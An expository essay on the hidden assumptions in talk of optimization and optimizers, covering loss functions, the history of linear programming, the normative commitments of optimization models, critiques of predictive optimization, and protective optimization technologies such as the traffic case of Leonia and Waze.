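# Hidden assumptions in the language of optimization and optimizers

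## What an optimization problem is and how the word spread

Optimization is the search for the best option in a set, according to some rule for ranking the options. Mathematicians use the word in an exact sense, for problems as different as scheduling machines and fitting a curve to data. Economists, biologists, engineers and researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, borrowed the word from them. People now call policies optimal, say that evolution optimizes, and describe some machines as optimizers. Every such statement assumes a set of options, a ranking of them, and someone or something that chooses. Mathematicians have to specify the options and the ranking, but other writers often leave them unstated.

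An optimization problem has a standard form:

maximize f(x) over all x in X

The *decision variable* x stands for what the person solving the problem can set. It may be one number, such as the price of a ticket, or a list of thousands, such as the hours each machine in a factory spends on each part. The *objective function* f gives every option a number, and a higher number means a better option. The *constraints* are conditions an option must meet, such as a budget or the length of a working day, and the options that meet them all make up the feasible set X. A solution is an option in X with the highest value of f. Minimizing a cost is the same problem with the sign of f reversed.

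Only the ranking of the options matters, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which one is best. Some problems have several solutions, and some have none (there is no largest number below 1). An option is optimal only for a particular f and X, and changing either may change which option is optimal.

### Fitting a line, training a network

Suppose someone wants a line through the origin, y = mx, that comes as close as possible to the points (1, 1) and (2, 3). The decision variable is the slope m, and without constraints the feasible set is all the real numbers. The line misses the first point by 1 − m and the second by 3 − 2m. No line hits both points, so the person needs a *loss*, a rule that turns the misses into one number to minimize.

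A common choice is the sum of the squared misses, (1 − m)² + (3 − 2m)², whose derivative, 10m − 14, is zero at m = 1.4. Another choice is the sum of their absolute sizes, |1 − m| + |3 − 2m|. Between m = 1 and m = 1.5 this sum equals 2 − m and falls as m grows; above 1.5 it equals 3m − 4 and rises, so the best slope is now 1.5. That line passes through (2, 3) and misses only the first point, while the line with slope 1.4 misses both points by a little. Someone who cared only about the larger of the two misses would choose a third slope, 4/3, from the same set of lines and with the same data.

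There can be good reasons to choose one loss over another, but they come from outside the problem. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets, without a theory to support it. Carl Friedrich Gauss later justified the method in two ways. In 1809 he assumed that the average of repeated measurements is the most probable value, which implies a particular bell-shaped law of error, and he derived the method from that law. In 1823 he assumed instead that an error matters in proportion to its square. According to the historical survey *The Method of Least Squares*, critics accused him of begging the question. Evidence can bear on the first argument because it depends on a claim about how errors arise, whereas the second depends on a judgement about how much errors matter.

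When there is only one unknown, we can find the best slope with a little algebra. For problems too large for that, we can use *gradient descent*, which starts with a guess, works out which way the loss slopes at that point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. For the squared loss above, suppose we start at m = 0. The derivative there is −14, so raising m lowers the loss. A step of 0.05 times 14 moves m to 0.7. The derivative is now −7, and the next steps move m to 1.05, then 1.225, then 1.3125. Each step halves the remaining distance to the best slope, 1.4.

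Engineers train a neural network in the same way, with far more unknowns. The network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a big language model has many billions of them. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network passages of text, and the network computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of text. In later stages, developers often replace the text with a score for the network's answers and shift the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

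Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and nobody shows that the final parameters are the best possible. The loss in the line example has a single lowest point, and small steps lead there. The loss of a large network has a far more complicated shape, and developers stop training when the results are good enough or the budget runs out. Saying that training has "optimized" a network means that a search improved it by a certain measure, which is a weaker claim than the mathematical word suggests.

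### From planning offices to machine learning

Large-scale optimization developed twice around the time of the Second World War. In the late 1930s the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust brought a production problem to the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who saw that many planning problems had the same form. In *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the English translation of his 1939 report, Kantorovich (1960) gave the example of a workshop with seven machines of three types, making an item from two parts. The workshop produces 77 complete items if each machine divides its day to make equal numbers of both parts, and 86 if each type of machine concentrates on the part for which it is relatively better suited.

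The goal in these problems came from the state plan. Kantorovich thought most of them did not arise under capitalism, where an owner picks whatever product sells best, but he was wrong. Tjalling Koopmans, who shared a Nobel prize with him, recounted in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975) that Kantorovich's work stayed unknown in the West until the late 1950s or early 1960s. By then Americans had developed the same model independently. Koopmans saw it as a merit of the theory that it started from technology and human needs, before any choice between markets and planning. A Soviet ministry and an American oil company used the same equations with different objectives.

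The American version came out of the Air Force. George Dantzig, a mathematician who had spent the war planning with desk calculators, took on the job of mechanizing that work in 1946. His first model had no objective function. Dantzig (1981) explained in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that planners had no way to use one. There are 70! ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, a number with more than a hundred digits, and no one could compare them all, so people in authority issued ground rules instead. Dantzig thought this confused means with ends. Commanders would say the goal was to win the war, but when pressed, an admiral would say it was to build battleships and an Air Force general would say it was to build bombers. In mid-1947 Dantzig made the objective explicit, as a weighted sum to minimize subject to linear equations and inequalities. That summer he found a practical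 way to solve such problems, the simplex method. Koopmans suggested the name *linear programming*, from "program", the military's word for a schedule of training, supply and deployment.

When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that the world is non-linear. The mathematician John von Neumann replied for Dantzig that people should use the method if their application satisfies its axioms, and not otherwise. Such conditions are *presuppositions*, things that must be true of a system before a term or method applies to it. Dantzig later conceded that the world is non-linear, but added that linear inequalities approximate most of the relations that planners meet.

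Methods like these became the core of operations research, the use of mathematics to advise on military and business decisions. Herbert Simon, who studied organizations, was an early dissenter. In the mid-1930s he had watched two city agencies in Milwaukee quarrel over how to divide a recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return of one against that of the other. Simon (1978) recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* that they couldn't, because nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced, and the two managers did not even agree on what a playground was for. The classical model of choice requires people to know all the alternatives, the consequences of each, and how they value those consequences now and will value them in the future. It also requires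 a consistent scale on which to compare them.

Simon's alternative was *satisficing*. A decision maker forms an idea of how good an option has to be, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets this standard. The standard rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. A person selling a house can do this without knowing what every possible buyer would offer. An adviser can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory choice for a more realistic one, and Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

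Economists mostly kept to maximizing, and extended it from the single firm to the whole economy. A firm has an obvious candidate for its objective, cost or profit. Koopmans found no such candidate for the growth of an economy over generations, and often no client who had asked for the answer. In a 1928 paper, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had refused on ethical grounds to give the welfare of later people less weight. Koopmans preferred to try several objective functions, compare the results, and only then judge between them. This is sensible, but it reverses the standard form, because the ranking of options now depends partly on what people think of the top-ranked option.

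Biologists took up optimization and game theory to explain the bodies and behaviour of animals. In machine learning, minimizing a loss became the ordinary way to build a system. Dantzig recalls in *Origins of the Simplex Method* that step-by-step descent was the first idea that came to him in the summer of 1947. Recht (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, traces how the mathematics of the 1940s came to define what people mean by rationality. Alignment researchers later began to write of "optimizers", roughly systems that search for or steer toward outcomes that rank high by some criterion, though their definitions differ.

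### Prescribing, describing and naming a mechanism

The word "optimization" has three uses in this history. One is to prescribe, as when Kantorovich and Dantzig used optimization to determine which schedule to adopt. A critic of a prescription can ask whether the objective was right and whether the constraints were real.

Others use it to *describe* how a system behaves. In this use, optimization "describes rather than dictates", as Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) put it in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*. Physicists can derive the path of a falling apple as the solution to a minimizing problem, and the bending of light in water from the rule that light takes the quickest route. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, pointed out that no one concludes from this that the apple deliberates or has freedom of choice. Such descriptions are useful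 because they save work. If a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs behaves as if it maximized profit, an economist can predict that it will buy less of any input whose price alone goes up, without looking inside the firm. The risk is that the description becomes empty. Samuelson recalled economists who said that people maximize their satisfaction but, when asked what satisfaction was, could answer only that it was whatever people's behaviour maximized.

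Third, the word can name a *mechanism* inside the system that generates options, compares them by a criterion and acts on the result. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations and plays the one with the highest score has such a mechanism, and an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement it.

A theory's success at describing behavior is weak evidence that it identifies the mechanism behind that behavior. For example, demand curves slope downward, as they would if shoppers maximized utility. But the economist Gary Becker, whom Simon did not consider hostile to the classical theory, showed that many other decision rules, some of them quite irrational, produce the same slope, because a higher price reduces what people can afford whatever rule they follow. Simon argued that researchers have to observe shoppers making decisions to learn how they make them.

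Training a neural network involves at least one optimizing mechanism, the program that adjusts the parameters. The trained network may or may not contain another. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in the bottle, so the cap is *optimized by* the designer. It is not *optimizing for* anything, because it runs no search of its own. A route planner on a phone does run a search, comparing routes and returning the fastest. A language model is optimized by gradient descent to predict text, but this alone does not settle whether the model pursues good prediction, some other goal, or no goal. The two ideas are easy to confuse because "optimized for" and "optimizing for" differ by only a few letters. Naming the process, as in "optimized by gradient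 descent", makes it clear which one is meant.

Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT in the 1980s and then left for the social sciences, described how such slips happen. He noticed that technical terms in AI have both a formal and an everyday sense. Formally, "planning" named a specific family of algorithms that build and carry out sequences of steps. In everyday speech it covers almost anything people do with a purpose. Researchers needed the formal sense to write the program and the everyday sense to make it impressive. But when they moved from one to the other without noticing, a narrow theory about algorithms came to look like a plain fact about human life, and anyone who doubted it seemed to deny that behaviour has any order at all. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, sees Agre's lasting contribution as pressing technical people to examine their own concepts. "Optimizer"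 can cause the same confusion. Formally it can mean any procedure that finds high values of a function, but in ordinary use it suggests an agent that wants something and will work around obstacles to get it. A writer who shows that something is an optimizer in the formal sense and then reasons from the ordinary sense has added an unstated assumption.

Four questions reveal such assumptions: what are the options, what ranks them, who or what chooses, and what is left out? In Kantorovich's workshop problem, the options are ways of dividing the machines' hours, which excludes buying an eighth machine. The number of complete items ranks them, because the state plan called for complete items. A planner chooses. The problem at first leaves out electricity, but Kantorovich's next version adds a constraint that caps the machines' total power use. For the falling apple, a physicist can identify the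 possible paths as the options and rank them by the quantity that the real path minimizes, but nothing chooses among them.

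## When "optimal" is taken to mean justified

An engineer who calls a bus timetable optimal is usually recommending it. But the timetable is best only for the objective and the set of options that someone chose. The word therefore doesn't settle whether to adopt the timetable, though it seems to. The choices of objective and options contain *normative commitments*, judgements about what matters, who decides and what may be ignored. Laufer and colleagues looked for these commitments by following an optimization from the first sketch of a model to the final decision.

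### From a situation to a model to a decision

They divide the process into modelling, measurement, computing and application. In modelling, an analyst turns a situation into an objective, decision variables and constraints. If a regulator wants to find the best fine for an offence, the analyst may represent the decision as a single number, the fine in dollars. Real fines come out of bureaucratic procedure and deliberation. A model that leaves those out can't address who should have the power to set a fine.

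Measurement connects the symbols to the world. A transit planner may describe a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level and ignore everything else. A delivery company may assume that a truck always covers the same distance per gallon, so that it doesn't have to measure the effects of speed and traffic lights.

Computing a solution involves choices that outsiders rarely see. Many realistic problems take too long to solve exactly, so analysts may solve a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows more options, or use an approximation algorithm, which finds a good option but not necessarily the best one. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that the answer will reach, say, 90 percent of the best possible value, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

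In the last stage, people act on the answer, assuming that the model fits the case and that the decision won't disrupt other decisions. Their action also changes what the next round of measurements will find, so the process often forms a loop.

Laufer and colleagues found six kinds of problem: misspecified values, badly drawn decision boundaries, neglect of other people's goals, faulty measurement, faulty solution steps, and the use of "optimal" as a justification.

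### Access as a constraint and as an objective

The simplest way to misspecify a value is to leave it out. A shirt company that minimizes the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The model looks the same whether the analysts never thought about the workers or knew of the danger and kept quiet, so critics need other evidence to tell carelessness from malice.

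Analysts can also treat a value as a constraint when it should be the objective, or the reverse. Laufer and colleagues contrast two cities. One hires private companies to run its transport and requires them to provide a certain level of service. The other has a public agency that provides as much access as its budget allows. Invented figures for three bus routes, A, B and C, show how much the results can differ.

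| Routes run | Daily profit (thousands of dollars) | People served |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 4,000 |
| C | −3 | 9,000 |
| A and B | 7 | 5,000 |
| A and C | 3 | 10,000 |
| B and C | −2 | 13,000 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 14,000 |

A company that maximizes profit but must serve at least 4,000 people will run routes A and B and serve 5,000. An agency that maximizes the number of people served but must not make an overall loss will run all three routes and serve 14,000. Both models include money and access, but they differ in which is the goal and which is the limit.

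The company's obligation turns out to have no effect, because A and B would be the most profitable plan without it. Laufer and colleagues call such a constraint trivial. If the city raised the minimum to 6,000, the company would do best to run all three routes, just as the agency does. So a constraint can protect a value, but only if someone sets the number well. Among the options that satisfy it, a constraint gives no reason to prefer one to another. A developer who has to include some rent-stabilized flats in a new tower will therefore tend to include the minimum. (The bus company overshoots its new minimum only because it cannot run half a route.)

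The opposite mistake is to treat a value as the objective when it belongs among the constraints. The safest car is one that is never driven, so safety can't be a car maker's highest goal, even though car makers advertise it that way.

### Boundaries, people and numbers

The table adds up the figures for separate routes, which assumes that the routes don't affect one another. If passengers from C transfer to A, closing C will reduce A's profit, and treating the routes separately draws the decision boundary badly. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a transit authority treats road tolls and carpool lanes as separate problems, although the toll affects how many people drive and the lanes affect how many pay. Decisions can also interact over time. The software PredPol used historical crime data to recommend where police patrol. Later studies modelled how such recommendations can reinforce themselves,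 as police return to places where they previously observed crime.

A model with one objective also tends to have one decision maker. A company board may decide that the best use of its earnings is to pay dividends, but it may put more into wages if it has union members. Models for staffing warehouses treat workers' time as something for managers to allocate. People outside the organization, such as those who live downstream from a factory, may not know that anyone made a decision. Some researchers have designed "protective optimization technologies" to help such people resist.

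Faulty measurement can do harm even when everyone agrees on the goal. Harry Markowitz devised a method for spreading money over assets to get the best expected return for a given risk. Practitioners found that it did worse than human judgement, and worse even than putting the same amount into every asset, because it relied on faulty estimates. Suppose ten shares will all return 5 percent, but estimates from past data range from 2 to 8 percent. The method will put the most money into the share estimated at 8, which has the largest upward error, and a more powerful solver would only do this more reliably. Philippe Jorion, whom Laufer and colleagues quote, concluded that the method systematically puts too much into the assets with the largest estimation errors, and so overstates how good the portfolio is.

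The portfolio analysts measured the right quantity badly, but Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a case in which the developers had chosen the wrong quantity. American health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. Algorithms of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The developers had trained this one to predict future health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer of them for extra care. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this problem.

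Errors in the solution steps are harder for outsiders to spot. A firm may solve a relaxed problem and call the answer optimal without mentioning the relaxation. It may also use a method under conditions where that method can fail. For example, gradient descent on a loss with many valleys can stop far above the lowest point.

### Is being optimal a reason to act?

The sixth problem concerns the word itself. People speak of an "optimal workforce strategy" without saying what the strategy is best for, and they expect the phrase to carry weight. Laufer and colleagues object that any decision can be framed as the solution to some optimization problem. Their objection can be set out as an argument:

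1. To call a decision optimal, and say no more, is to say that it ranks first in some optimization problem.
2. Every decision ranks first in some optimization problem.
3. So the bare claim that a decision is optimal is true of every decision, including terrible ones.
4. A claim that is true of every option gives no reason to choose one option over another.
5. So the bare claim that a decision is optimal gives no reason to make it.

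The second premise is easy to prove. Any decision is optimal if we give it a score of 1 and every other option a score of 0, or if we shrink the feasible set until no other option is left. Less artificially, replacing "maximize" with "minimize" makes the worst plan optimal. A manager who has already decided to close route C can choose profit as the objective, one who wants to keep only route A can choose profit per passenger, and both can show a correct calculation.

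The first premise is weak because people often do say more, or the context supplies the rest. In Kantorovich's workshop, everyone knew that the goal was complete items. "Optimal" meant best for that goal, which is not true of every schedule, and anyone who wanted complete items had a good reason to follow the plan. The argument doesn't apply to this use of the word. Logical validity is similar. We can build a valid argument for any conclusion if we are free to choose the premises, but a valid argument from true premises is still an excellent reason to believe its conclusion. Likewise, solving an optimization problem transfers whatever justification the problem had to the solution, without adding any.

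It therefore matters whether the objective or the decision came first. The manager chooses an objective to fit a decision already made, then presents the decision as though it had followed from the objective. Koopmans's habit of comparing several objectives may look similar, but he did it openly, to help people judge the objectives.

### The reply that better models will do

A defender of optimization can accept all of this and answer that the examples are modelling mistakes. Someone left out the factory's workers or measured cost instead of need, and a better model would fix the problem. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes this view of social media. If outrage holds people's attention, a platform that optimizes for attention will spread outrage. On this view, the optimizer worked as intended, and the fault lies in a short-term objective that leaves out most of the people affected. Laufer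 and colleagues do not deny that good models exist, and they call optimization a powerful tool whose assumptions don't necessarily cause problems.

An explicit objective also gives critics something to inspect. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias in the health algorithm partly because they could see its objective function, and they described this access as unusual. Nobody can inspect a committee's private reasons in that way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) similarly argues for giving AI systems several explicit objectives, since people can then ask which trade-off a system made and what would have happened under a different one.

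*Robust* methods are a technical answer to the portfolio problem. The analyst gives each uncertain figure a range of values and looks for a plan that does reasonably well across the whole range, so a share is no longer chosen just because one estimate happened to be too high. These methods would not have helped the patients, because the problem in their case was what the figures stood for.

Multi-objective optimization is the standard remedy when goals conflict, and the conflicts can be severe. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) searched for the best taxes and consumption limits in a simulated society. The policy best for survival kept 13 percent of the population alive. The policy best for equality lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.39 to 0.16, but kept only 1 percent alive.

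One way to combine goals is to give each a weight and add them up. In the bus example, the city could count each person served as worth a certain number of cents. Adding route C to A and B costs 3,000 dollars a day and serves 9,000 more people, so the best plan changes when a person served is worth about 33 cents. A *Pareto* method instead puts off choosing the weights. It discards every plan that some other plan matches or beats on all goals and beats on at least one. The plans that remain form the Pareto frontier. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the frontier between a decision maker's goals and fairness to the people affected, and allow for principles of justice other than equality.

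In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) offer a procedure for repairing a model. An analyst starts with the original problem and lists everyone it affects, including people whose goals it left out. Economists call effects on such people *externalities*. The analyst then works out why the model missed them, whether from ignorance, error or a focus on short-term gains, and picks a method to quantify the effects. Finally, the analyst traces feedback and decides whether the correction belongs in daily operations, rules, monitoring or long-term strategy. These last two steps come from systems thinking, which studies how the parts of a system influence one another over time.

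In their main example, a company cuts queues at the water cooler by giving each employee a time slot. Colleagues in different slots stop meeting, which reduces trust and the exchange of ideas. The repaired model minimizes waiting time plus a term for each pair of employees. This term adds a penalty if the two are in different slots and subtracts a benefit if they share one. Managers then adjust these penalties and benefits as they monitor satisfaction and output.

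This model is better, but it still reflects the company's goals. Nokhiz and colleagues recognize that employees want good relationships with one another, yet they set out to count the interactions that raise productivity, so a friendship that doesn't raise it would again be left out. In their hiring example, they require every group's hiring rate to be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. This makes fairness a constraint, and maximizing candidates' scores gives no incentive to exceed the minimum. Laufer and colleagues had described the same weakness (Nissenbaum is an author of both papers). The cases are worked examples on paper, so they don't show how well the procedure would work in a real company.

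### What a better model leaves open

Only two plans in the bus table are on the Pareto frontier: running routes A and B, and running all three routes. The method has ruled out some bad plans, but the city must still choose between 3,000 dollars a day and service for 9,000 more people, which is the choice the company and the agency disagreed about.

Perhaps the city council cannot rank these two plans. They may be equally good, or they may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Philosophers tell the cases apart by slightly improving one option. If the plans were exactly equal, an extra ten dollars of profit would make one of them better, so if the council still can't rank them, they were not equal.

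Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that the usual multi-objective methods cannot recognize such cases. A weighted sum gives every plan a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the method rules out incommensurability from the start. The Pareto frontier cannot pick out the hard cases either, because it also contains easy ones. If closing route C saved only one dollar, the plan without C would still be on the frontier. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality and other values share no common measure, concludes that multi-objective methods postpone the weighing of values but do not remove the need for it. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) adds that some constraints cannot be traded off at all, and that a score that ignores context will miss constraints that apply only in certain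 situations.

Kangyu Wang sketches a partial remedy, in which a system could contain many scoring rules with slightly different weights and treat a choice as settled only when they all give the same result. Suppose the acceptable values for a person served run from 20 to 50 cents. The rules will then give different results for route C, and the system can flag the choice as hard. If the values run from 50 cents to a dollar, keeping the route will score higher under every rule. The remedy can therefore help a system identify hard choices, but people still have to decide which weights are acceptable. Some philosophers deny that incommensurability exists and think there is always a right answer, though we may not know it. Even if they are correct, a solver cannot find that answer from a list of profits and passengers.

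Another question is who has the standing to decide. Kangyu Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sending organs further gives sicker patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but longer journeys raise costs and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers found the policies on the Pareto frontier and left the choice among them to policymakers. They could have optimized the way of choosing too, but someone would have had to set the objective for that problem, which would have raised the same question of standing.

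A better model can therefore correct mistakes of fact and add effects that a careful analyst could have included, but it doesn't settle what to want when people disagree, or whose wishes should count.

### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticize predictive optimization and reject the idea that better modelling will fix it. They use the term for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, and neither does training a model to imitate admissions officers. Predictive optimization appeals to policymakers because it seems to let them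 choose whichever rule predicts most accurately instead of arguing about what the rule should be.

To see how common such systems are, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top hundred results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a leading machine learning conference, and data science competitions with large prizes. They found 47 likely examples and chose eight that were in use, well enough documented, widespread and serious in their effects. The eight include COMPAS, which courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial; a tool that helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment; and ImpactPro, the health-cost algorithm. They then checked each system for seven flaws.

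A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave school, but extra tutoring won't help if the student's family is moving away. The decision can also change the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Developers often predict the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people in the training data may also differ from the people the system is used on. One pre-trial tool drew on 1.5 million cases, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in those data, so courts there detain too many people.

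Many social outcomes are also hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant, but a simple formula using only two did nearly as well. The next flaw comes from a mathematical result. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score that means the same thing for both will in practice wrongly flag a larger share of one group than of the other. Developers therefore have to choose between two kinds of fairness, a score that means the same thing for both groups and equal rates of wrongful flags.

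The two remaining flaws concern how people can respond. People judged by a system need a way to challenge it, but explanations and appeals use up the time and money that automation was supposed to save. A Dutch welfare fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had little recourse, and the government eventually resigned over it. People also change their behaviour to suit a measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Under one proposed score, kidneys would have gone to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. This would have improved the chances of patients whose kidneys failed young, giving people a reason to take less care of their kidneys.

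Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for every one of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. The partial evidence includes findings about similar systems and the researchers' own reasoning, and it was all they had for Velogica, a life insurance tool. They chose the eight systems for their importance, so the result cannot show how common the flaws are in general. They argue instead that the flaws are general because they arise from steps which all such systems share. Developers could fix some of them, for example by running experiments to see which interventions work. But experiments can take years, and these systems are appealing because they are quick and cheap to set up.

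Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate unless its developers show otherwise, and they give developers 27 questions to answer. They would ask less of a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday than of a court, because the stakes are lower. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) illustrates how much evidence an exception might need. In its field experiment in college admissions, human reviewers saw scores from one of two models, and which model's scores they saw made no systematic difference to their decisions. This eases the worry that an arbitrary choice of model determines applicants' outcomes, but it doesn't show whether either model was suitable for the job.

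Supporters of prediction can fairly point out that the alternatives also have flaws. Human judges are inconsistent and biased, and written rules are often crude, untested and shaped by interest groups. One well-known proposal would use predictions to spare people hip and knee replacements if they were likely to die within a year of surgery. Replacing the riskiest tenth of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Judging whether this is an improvement requires deciding how many postponed operations are acceptable to avoid one futile one, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy.

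Wang and colleagues discuss alternatives including lotteries among qualified applicants and simple public categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials put people into broad groups rather than ranking each person by predicted risk of death. Health workers went early because they were at risk and because they deserved it for the danger they had faced. People could see roughly when their turn would come and argue that another group should go first.

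Prioritizing some categories of people can itself create disparities, however. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, used data on people in the shelters of a large North American city and assumed no discrimination within any category. If the city had housing for 5 percent of them and put families before single adults, 5.5 percent of refugees and 4.4 percent of other people would get a home. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, while someone waiting for a home may notice that refugees have a 26 percent better chance. Reserving 70 percent of the places for families and 30 percent for single adults would cut that advantage to 13 percent but would house fewer families.

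## Harms outside the objective, and tools for those affected

Only a model's owner can repair it from the inside. People who live beside a shortcut don't own the navigation app that fills their street with cars, and many of them don't use it either. Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa (2018), in *POTs*, proposed technical tools that such people could use themselves, which they named *protective optimization technologies*. A longer version by Kulynych, Overdorf, Troncoso and Gürses (2020) includes a formal model and two worked cases.

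### Working software in a worse world

The longer version begins with requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a program is for. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson distinguished the machine from the world it enters. A *requirement* describes how people want the world to be, such as riders being able to find cars, while a *specification* describes only how the program should respond to the signals it receives. Engineers derive the specification from the requirement by making assumptions about the world. When those assumptions are false or incomplete, a program can meet its specification while the world gets worse.

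Suppose Uber's software treats all drivers with the same customer ratings alike. It would still block too many minority drivers, because customers rate them unfairly and low ratings get drivers blocked. Studies have also linked Uber to more congestion and less public support for buses and trains, effects that fall outside the software's task of matching riders with drivers.

Harms that fall outside a system's objective are externalities, and *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) lists seven common kinds. Some fall on people who don't use the product, and others on users who matter less to the company. For example, Pokémon Go, a phone game that people play outdoors, put fewer creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods. Companies may also test new features on the public, who bear the risk, or collect so much data in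 pursuit of accuracy that a few firms end up holding most of it. Making the algorithm fairer may not help. If Uber keeps wages low, sharing riders equally among groups of drivers still leaves them all with low wages.

### The provider's estimate and the real benefit

In the formal model, a provider chooses the settings θ of its system. Its own utility, such as profit, is U(θ). The real benefit to society is B(θ), but the provider has only an estimate of B. Even a provider that cares about society may therefore choose settings θ\* that look good by its estimate, when the real B would have led it to choose others, θ°. The size of the externality is the shortfall in real benefit:

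ΔB = B(θ°) − B(θ\*)

In this example, which uses invented figures, a navigation app sets the number of cars it sends through a town each hour.

| Cars per hour | Gain to drivers (U) | Loss to residents | Real benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 | 9 | 12 | −3 |

An app that serves only its drivers sends 300 cars. The real benefit is then −3 when it could have been 1, a shortfall of 4. An app that counts half of residents' loss sends 200 cars, and the shortfall is 1. Gürses and colleagues give three reasons to expect such shortfalls: providers may not know how they affect outsiders, may not be able to afford to account for those effects, or may profit from ignoring them.

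Economists usually try to change the provider's own optimization problem, and Nokhiz and colleagues describe two ways. A Pigouvian tax charges the provider for the harm. With a charge of 4 for every hundred cars, the first app would do best to send 100. In Coasian bargaining, the two sides make a deal. Cutting traffic from 300 cars to 100 leaves the drivers 4 worse off and the residents 8 better off, so any payment between 4 and 8 would benefit both sides. Bargaining works when everyone knows who has the right to what and negotiating costs little, but neither may be true for a small town facing a global company.

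Overdorf and colleagues would also prefer providers to take responsibility, through careful design, regulation, taxation and democratic governance. They meant protective technologies for cases where that hasn't happened. People outside the company can't change its objective, but they can change some of what its system senses. If x stands for the inputs as they are and x′ for the changed inputs, the designer of a protective technology solves a problem with two levels:

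choose x′ to keep the cost C(x → x′) low and the benefit B_pot(θ\*) high,

where θ\* is the setting that maximizes U(x′, θ)

The second line is the provider's optimization problem. The provider maximizes its own utility whatever the inputs are, so the designer predicts its response to each possible change and looks for a change that takes few resources and produces a good response. B_pot is the designer's definition of benefit, which may differ from B.

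Suppose the town slows its streets until no driver gains by leaving the highway. Drivers lose their gain of 9, residents avoid their loss of 12, and real benefit rises from −3 to 0. The tax would have raised it to 1. Slower streets also delay residents. Residents are still better off if their loss from the delay is less than 12, but residents and drivers together are better off only if it is less than 3. A town that counts only its residents could therefore choose a remedy that does more harm than good overall.

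### Slowing the streets of Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York City. Drivers have cut through the town for decades, and the crowdsourced navigation app Waze brought many more. Gürses and colleagues represented the town as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, each with an estimated travel time. They didn't know Waze's algorithm, so they assumed it sends drivers through the town whenever that is faster than the highway.

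The town can slow a segment with a lower speed limit, a stop sign or speed bumps. Long segments get a higher weight, because changing them is likely to affect the town more. A solver then looks for the set of segments with the lowest total weight that, when slowed, makes *every* path through the town at least as slow as the highway. Slowing one street achieves little if a parallel street stays fast, so segments that many fast paths share make good targets.

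Without any changes, crossing Leonia takes about 4 minutes, and Waze starts diverting drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town may slow each chosen segment by up to 25 percent, it can delay the diversion until highway traffic slows to 26 mph, and with a limit of 75 percent, until 19 mph. Lieusaint, a French town near Paris with 645 junctions and 1,248 segments, takes 7 minutes to cross and starts to receive diverted traffic when the highway slows to 16 mph. Slowing its streets by up to 75 percent delays this until the highway slows to just under 10 mph. If the highway comes to a standstill, no change to the streets will keep drivers out.

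The drawback is slower travel for residents. Gürses and colleagues measured this as the average increase in travel time between any two points in town. The increase was much larger with the 75 percent limit than with the milder ones, and larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

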